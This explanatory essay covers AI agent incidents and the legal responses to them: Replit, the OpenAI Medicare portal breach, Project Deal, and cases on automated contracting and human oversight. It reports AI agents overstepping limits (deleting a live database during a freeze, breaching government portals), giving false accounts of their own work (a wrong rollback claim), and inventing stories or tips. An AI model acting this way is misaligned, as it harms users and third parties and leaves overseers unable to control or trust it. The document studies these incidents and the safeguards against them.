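Replit's agent builds and runs software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He wanted the agent to work largely alone because he was not writing the code himself. His almost daily posts about the project on X are the main source for what happened.

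About nine days in, Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, deleting records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged breaking his instruction and wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing what looked like an empty database. It also told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not recover the data, but he tried it and it worked.

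The agent's talk of panic is poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with why the mistake happened. A log of the agent's commands is more reliable. The agent's false claim about the rollback was more dangerous than its talk of panic, because Lemkin could have lost the data by believing it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began separating each app's development database from its live one, so that an agent testing a change could damage only test data. It also started work on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes with a user but cannot make them. Masad pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from a backup, and he promised Lemkin a refund.

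### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating a model it did not intend to release. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to a company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI sets such tasks so that a model learns to find and interpret published statistics for itself. The company expected the model to use only public figures, but ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

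Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

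The agent obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the service. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that officials said the portal is separate from the systems that handle people's claims and personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

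In its first email to the government, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials, but by the end of September it was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the first email would have had less reason to replace its passwords and keys.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
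| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

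OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old runs, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a day before the date in the tabled documents. OpenAI told the government about four weeks after the discovery, through an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

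Services Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's review also identified activity at three other public bodies, not all of it clearly improper. The material agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. OpenAI could not tell how much of the information Victoria's health department had meant to leave open. A public tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau returned settings and logs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) also mentions a notice about a sixth government site.

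### The October hearing and the government's review

OpenAI apologised in a post dated 28 September 2026, *How we will do better for Australia*. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said that the access should not have happened and that OpenAI should have handled its response better. He promised to notify other affected parties "promptly and directly".

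Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case that the company chose.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used its models that way, because under some arrangements Anthropic keeps no record of what they do.

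The government had already ordered a rapid review. In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for advice on which incidents companies should have to report, to whom, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

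News reports differ on what the Australian government has committed to. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue. The recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese has therefore announced an intention, which still needs a standard or a law to take effect. Ministers have spoken of passing AI safety legislation in 2027.

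Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but nobody has tested that claim. The federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime.

### Instructions and access limits

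Lemkin's freeze had the same weakness as telling the permit agent to "only renew", because the agent could still do what he had forbidden. An access limit would have blocked the deletion even if the agent ignored him. He complained afterwards that Replit gave him no way to enforce the freeze. Separate databases prevent the agent from deleting live data during development, and a planning-only mode prevents it from changing the code.

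Even a small chance of disobedience adds up over a long job. If an agent takes 1,000 actions during a freeze, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of altering live data, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Its user could infer little from good behaviour over the first 100 actions, especially since agents in the Princeton tests varied their steps even on identical tasks.

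An access limit also blocks useful work. An agent without access to the live database, for example, cannot repair a fault in it overnight. Someone has to approve each finished change and apply it to the live database, which amounts to prior approval and takes the same labour.

Access limits can also be faulty. The Medicare portal restricted access to its non-public files, but the agent got past those restrictions. OpenAI could also have limited the agent to approved sites, and it has since tightened its network restrictions. But the approved list might well have included the portal, which publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for. OpenAI would also have needed to restrict what the agent could do on the portal.

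Sometimes only the deployer can usefully limit what an agent does. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model it was testing had used an online form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police cannot close the form to strangers without losing real tips, but Anthropic could stop its test agents from submitting anything to outside websites.

Instructions remain necessary because nobody can list in advance every site and action that an agent should avoid. *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (UA.News, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity professor at Monash University who wants agents to treat blocked access as a boundary rather than a problem to solve. That would help where technical barriers are weak, but a deployer cannot rely on it until tests show that the agent behaves this way consistently.

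### Reversibility, detection and notification

Lemkin recovered his data because a usable earlier version existed. Without one, noticing the deletion at once would not have helped him. A company also has to discover a deletion before its backups expire. If it keeps backups for seven days and discovers the deletion on the eighth, it cannot recover the data.

When an agent handles confidential records, copying is harder to reverse than deletion, because a backup can restore lost files but cannot undo disclosure. Services Australia took the portal offline and moved its information to a more secure environment, which protects the files from future intruders. OpenAI can delete its own copies, but the agency has to rely on the company's assurance that none remain.

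Lemkin found out quickly because he was working with the agent on his own database. Services Australia did not know the agent existed, and when its own monitoring failed to detect the intrusion, it depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach. Affected people who have no contact with the deployer are usually in the same position, so a duty to notify matters more for third parties than for users.

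Prompt notice also lets the agency fix the weakness before someone else exploits it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. That figure may be too low for most systems, but OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government portal for four weeks before telling the agency responsible.

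A duty to notify depends on someone looking for incidents. OpenAI learned of the breach through a retrospective review of "billions" of runs, and a company that never did such a review would have had nothing to report. Harsh penalties for incidents found this way could discourage companies from looking. HeadTopics reports that companies which report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce this problem. Requiring companies to keep logs would also help, because they cannot search deleted records.

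The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Staff at Services Australia first read OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. A direct contact would have saved some of that time. The government will also have to choose a threshold for reporting, because if companies had to report every failed attempt to open a restricted page, staff could miss the serious notices among the trivial ones.

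### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing rate

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the release was a form of prior approval applied to a whole model, and it protected outsiders without requiring them to detect problems themselves. This protection depended on OpenAI testing for the right behaviour and accepting the commercial cost of a bad result.

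"Not reliably" could mean that the model overstepped in one run out of five or one out of 10,000. An agency deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the rate for the kind of task it would assign. That rate can't be calculated from reported incidents, because users whose agents obeyed a freeze had no reason to post about it, as Lemkin did.

Knowing the size of OpenAI's review is not enough to calculate how often agents overstep when a site refuses them data. If the company examined a billion runs and found six in which an agent overstepped, the overall rate would be one in about 167 million. But if only 10,000 of those runs involved an agent that wanted data a site had refused to give it, the rate among them would be one in about 1,700. The review may also have missed some cases, which would make both rates too low.

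The incidents also don't show whether agents overstep more often than people do. People make similar mistakes, as when an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its live database in 2017 and the company lost about six hours of its users' work. A fair comparison would require giving agents and trained researchers the same question and access, withholding some of the data they need, and counting how many in each group try to get it anyway.

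## When an outcome goes against the user: trading and bargaining agents

An agent can stay within its authority and still leave its user worse off. Suppose the café owner asks an agent to buy a used espresso machine for up to €2,000 and soon regrets the purchase. The bad outcome has four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
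| Error | The agent misreads a listing and buys a machine without a pump | Fixing the fault; compensation from the deployer |
| Bad luck after a sound choice | The agent buys a good machine cheaply, and the pump fails a week later | A warranty or insurance |
| An instruction that misstated her interest | She asked for the cheapest machine, and it needs a power supply the café lacks | Questions before the purchase; better limits |
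| An agent serving someone else | The agent picks the dearer of two equal machines because its seller pays the deployer a commission | Disclosure or a ban on such payments |

It is easy to mistake bad luck for an agent's error. Suppose an agent is choosing between two similar machines. One costs €1,200 and has a 5% chance of needing a €1,000 repair, while the other costs €1,500 and has a 1% chance of needing the same repair. Their expected costs are €1,250 and €1,510, so the first is the better choice even if it later breaks down. A deployer who adjusted the agent after every breakdown would teach it to overpay for reliability.

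It is hard to tell from one purchase that an agent is serving someone else, as the dairy's biased milk agent does. If the agent chose the commission-paying seller in 130 of 200 otherwise equal cases, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, since 200 flips of a fair coin produce 130 or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries. The deployer has all 200 records, but the café owner has only the records of her own purchases.

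### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Several of these explanations applied to the same loss in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which are standing offers that let other people buy or sell at any time. Its Quoter program set these orders using prices from other exchanges.

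B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange using software written mostly by its director, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders to calculate from, it would have stopped, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The trades came about in four steps:

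1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. The alert that should have reported this was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders.
3. On 19 April the exchange calculated from the few orders left that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed from Quoine. It automatically began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price.
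4. B2C2's software had also run short of orders and was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin. Once the cheaper offers had gone, the exchange accepted B2C2's.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital, owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether a customer could pay. The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades. Its terms made a filled order irreversible, so B2C2 sued.

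Both companies' trading programs were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same input. The outcome still surprised everyone because each side foresaw only part of it. Boonen knew his software would quote a price of 10 bitcoin if orders ran out, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept. Quoine had built the exchange to buy at any price when it closed a loan, but had not expected an offer like B2C2's to be the best one left. Repeated tests of either program alone would not have revealed the problem, but a test of both together with the Quoter disconnected might have.

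Pulsar's loss began with Quoine's error over the passwords. The instruction "best available price" was also poor because it had no upper limit, and the program was partly serving Quoine by protecting its loan. A limit of 0.06 bitcoin, 50% above the market rate, would have kept the cost of 309 ether below 19 bitcoin. But some of the loan might then have stayed open while prices moved against Quoine.

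### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Singapore law recognises this defence in two forms. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

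Either rule was hard to apply because no person on either side knew about the trades as they happened. The four judges in the majority looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew, since a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. If they had considered only what he knew when he wrote it, a trader who later discovered a fault could have left his program running to profit from it.

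They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The defence failed for two reasons:

- **The kind of mistake.** The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The majority treated this as a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, whereas the common-law defence requires a mistake about their terms.
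- **Boonen's knowledge.** He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual markets. He had not considered the exchange's forced purchases, and he did not know that the Quoter had failed. His email came too late to count, and the majority thought it suggested that he had not planned to exploit a breakdown.

Quoine had also asked the courts to imagine the traders meeting face to face. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin in trust for B2C2.

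The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and concluded that any such trader would have recognised a major error, as Boonen did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall.

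Mance's test gives the fairer result at 250 times the market rate, but it would be harder to apply at twice the rate, when a trader might reasonably suspect a shortage instead of a fault. Cancelling a trade late can also harm other people. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance chose equity partly because it lets a court refuse to cancel a trade when an innocent buyer would suffer.

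A clear cancellation rule could have prevented the dispute. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this notice was not part of its contract with B2C2.

The majority's approach would also be harder to apply to a language model, which can choose a price that nobody wrote into it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how Singapore's rules on mistake might apply to algorithms that can give different outputs for the same input and run without a person involved. A court could examine what the model's developer, deployer or user knew, but perhaps none of them had thought about the price.

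### The UN model law

In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. The official text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat an automated system as a tool with no will or legal personality of its own, so a person or organisation must answer for what it does.

If the parties have agreed on a method of attribution, Article 7 applies it. Otherwise, it attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A party cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

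Article 8 is optional. It stops a party from relying on an action if the party responsible for the action "could not reasonably have expected" it, and the party relying on it "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the responsible party did not expect it. The article covers deterministic programs as well as AI, and the parties can agree to a different rule.

Neither article applied to the Quoine trades, but they show how a court might approach a similar case:

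- **Attribution.** The Singapore court treated the two customers as the buyers. Under Article 7, they could argue that Quoine was the real user, because it controlled the program and benefited when the program closed their loans. Quoine could reply that it was acting on their behalf, and the article leaves the law of agency in place.
- **The buyers' expectations.** They knew that the exchange could close their positions automatically. But the trial judge accepted that Pulsar had never contemplated prices so far from the market, and a court could well find that no reasonable trader would have.
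- **B2C2's knowledge.** The result depends on when a court assesses this. During the trades, nobody at B2C2 knew about them. By the next morning, when B2C2 wanted to keep the bitcoin, Boonen had recognised a breakdown.
- **Agreement.** B2C2 could argue that the irreversibility clause replaced Article 8. The buyers could answer that the clause was in each trader's contract with Quoine, not in the contracts between the traders.

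Article 8 therefore does not settle the disagreement between Mance and the majority. UNCITRAL expressly ties only the first condition to the time of the action. Trading partners can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing in advance which trades they may reverse. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted for the European Law Institute, provides terms for such agreements, but the institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

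### A chatbot's promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

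Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

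The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a misleading statement, not a contract made by software. But it applies the same principle as Article 7, that the organisation using a system is responsible for its output. The error was also much harder for the other side to notice than the one in Quoine. A customer would have good reason to doubt a chatbot that offered a transatlantic flight for one dollar, but a refund within 90 days is a plausible offer.

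### Project Deal

Moffatt could prove the loss by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy, but a user whose agent bargains badly may have nothing to compare the deal with. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 by having agents built on its Claude models trade belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees.

Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated in ordinary language, without asking its user for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice using only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

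The employees carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The trades in the other three markets were simulated, and their results let Anthropic compare how the two models performed for the same people and goods.

| Comparison | Opus's advantage over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person, in the two mixed markets | About 2 more |
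| Price of the same item when selling, in the two mixed markets | $3.64 higher |
| Price of the same item when selling, across all four markets | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying, across all four markets | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

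The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

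These ratings are weaker evidence than the prices. Employees were judging Haiku deals that never led to an exchange of goods, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. They might have judged more carefully if larger sums of their own money had been at stake. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes both models and charges more for Opus, so an independent test in an ordinary market would be useful.

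Haiku was a weaker negotiator, and the cost became visible only when Anthropic compared many deals. This does not fit neatly into any of the four explanations, because no single deal had to contain an obvious error and Haiku was not working for someone else. Asking the owner to approve each deal first might not have helped, since an owner with no other offer could easily have accepted $38 for a broken bike. Seeing recent prices for similar bikes would have given her a reason to refuse.

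Telling an agent to bargain harder did not help much either. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less.

Other problems arose because the interviews, which lasted less than ten minutes, left gaps in what the agents knew. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste well but did not know that he didn't need a second one. Another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. The story did no apparent harm, but an invented claim about a bike's condition could mislead a buyer.

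### Duties of loyalty

Some legal scholars want AI agents to serve their users as a trustee serves the person whose property the trustee manages. A trustee must put that person's interests first, avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and not profit secretly from the position. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues proposed that designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and give priority to users. Since software has no legal personality, the deployer would have to owe these duties.

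A ban on hidden payments would be the most useful rule for the café owner. If the seller of the more expensive espresso machine paid the deployer €100, the deployer would have to refuse the money, give it to her, or get her informed consent to keep it. An investigator could find the payment in the deployer's accounts without working out why the model chose that machine. The rule could apply even if the machine was worth its price, so she wouldn't have to prove a loss.

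Disclosure alone would protect her less. She cannot tell from a notice that "some sellers pay us" whether a payment affected this purchase, and she may have delegated the task because she had no time to check. A more useful notice would state the payment and show the best alternative from a seller who paid nothing. The law would also have to stop deployers from removing the duty in their terms of service, as Doctronic tried to do with malpractice liability.

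A single company may also represent both sides of a deal. In Project Deal, Anthropic's models negotiated for both buyers and sellers, and each extra dollar a seller received was one a buyer paid. A human agent generally needs both clients' informed consent to do this. A deployer would also have to keep the buyer's highest acceptable price from reaching the seller's agent.

Quoine had a similar conflict because it was both the lender and the operator of the program that closed its customers' loans. Mance thought that a lender selling a borrower's assets must consider the borrower's interests, and that Quoine therefore had to reverse the trades if it legally could.

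Loyalty does not guarantee competence, so trustees also owe a duty of care. A Haiku agent could be loyal and still sell the bike for $38. For software agents, a duty of care could mean testing them before use and telling users how they perform against other agents. A duty of loyalty would not have protected Moffatt either, because he was dealing with the airline's agent.

The duty may also conflict with companies' obligations to investors. Lina Khan and David Pozen made this objection to similar proposals for social media companies in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), noting that directors must serve shareholders while the business profits from users' data. The conflict would be smaller for an agent whose users pay a flat fee than for one that earns money from sellers.

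A loyal agent may also harm other people. It could hide a crack in the frame of a bike it is selling to get its user a better price, or keep trying to open restricted files because its user wants the data. Trustees may not break the law for a beneficiary, and an agent's duty to its user would need the same limit. The deployer should be liable when the agent deceives the other side or violates someone's rights, even if the user benefits.

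That limit still allows an agent to take advantage of a weaker one. In Project Deal, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same stone for $35. A buyer's agent that warned Haiku's user about the low price would fail its own user. A marketplace could instead show everyone recent prices for similar goods, which would help the seller without making the buyer's agent work against the buyer.

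## Human oversight in law and in experiments

Someone who reviews an automated decision needs enough information to disagree with it and the power to change it. European law tries to secure both. Studies of doctors, social workers and programmers give mixed evidence on how well people review such decisions.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express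 their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, in which an organisation has an employee sign whatever the software produces. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

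People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. But the lender did not have this information, and if SCHUFA was right, SCHUFA did not count as the decision-maker. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU was worried that nobody would then have to explain the refusal.

The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court reached this conclusion because a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the bank's refusal to lend to the woman, and whether the scoring fell under a lawful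 exception.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people do not invoke it. This helps those who never learn software was involved. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied the court's reasoning to AI more widely. DataGuidance reports his office's view that an AI system's suggestions could count as decisions if they play a significant role in what people decide.

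It is hard to measure how much people rely on an AI's suggestions. A high rate of agreement, as when arbitrators rarely change an AI's draft, can mean either that people defer to the system or that its recommendations are good. An agency could learn more from how an official responds to recommendations that the agency knows are wrong.

### What a reviewer must understand and be able to change

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

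The table's left column summarises the requirements, using DLA Piper's account and the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal. The right column applies them to an official who reviews an agent's housing benefit decisions.

| The reviewer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | She knows that it often misreads the income of people with two jobs |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies | She can see that refusals have doubled since Monday |
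| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a refusal she would not have made herself |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that "80% confidence" refers to the agent's reading of the documents, not to the claimant's honesty |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can award the benefit after the agent has refused it |
| Stop the system safely | She can halt it without leaving payments half processed |

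Human oversight is worth little unless the reviewer can both see the evidence, such as payslips, and override the result. Australia's aged-care assessors had met the people they assessed, but for a time they had to accept the result of an assessment tool.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second checker sees the first one's signature and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. Even separate checkers may be fooled by the same strong resemblance, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%.

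These duties do not apply yet, although Article 22 does. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess access to essential services, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

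*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people work. An official who has four minutes to review each claim, for example, may know about the bias but not have time to guard against it.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* points out that more accurate software can be harder to supervise, because people who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. If an official reviews 40 claims a day and the agent gets 4% of them wrong, she encounters one or two errors a day. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she encounters about one every 25 working days. Claimants are much better off, but the official gets little practice at spotting mistakes.

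### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who checks the output. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

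Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Officials reviewing the decisions correct 20 of the errors, but they also wrongly change 3% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 27 new errors. After review, 107 claims are wrong, so the results are slightly worse even though the agency can now tell every claimant that a person checked her case.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

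Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that weak review should be improved. Following work by Sterz and co-authors, they say a reviewer must want to do the job well, be rewarded for doing so, and have the competence for it. Many official reviewers lack at least one of these. For example, an official with a daily quota will find it harder to meet if she reads each file closely.

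Green could accept all of that and still ask for proof that the improved review works. The disagreement matters most when an agency has changed its review process but does not know whether the change helped. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency knew. That protects claimants from the algorithm's errors but leaves them with the delays and mistakes of the existing process. A limited trial in which officials also decide every case unaided would produce the evidence without exposing claimants to untested review.

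### Studies of human reviewers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how faulty advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 physicians each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was about 14 percentage points.

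If the faulty recommendations caused the whole gap, they lowered physicians' scores by an average of 28 points on each of those three cases. The physicians could read the full case and were free to ignore the advice. They had also completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so making reviewers aware of the problem did not solve it.

The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. The partly bad advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer, they would do less total harm, but physicians might trust the advice more and miss a larger share of the errors.

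A study of colonoscopies raises a different concern, that people may lose skills while working with AI. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

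| | Examinations without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before routine AI use | 795 | 28.4% |
| After routine AI use | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points means about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 had an adenoma detected. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be small.

This was an observational study without random assignment, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software. The result doesn't show that AI harmed patients overall, because it excludes the examinations done with AI. It matters for oversight because a hospital relies on doctors to find adenomas unaided when the software fails.

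Human review did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A statistical tool gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

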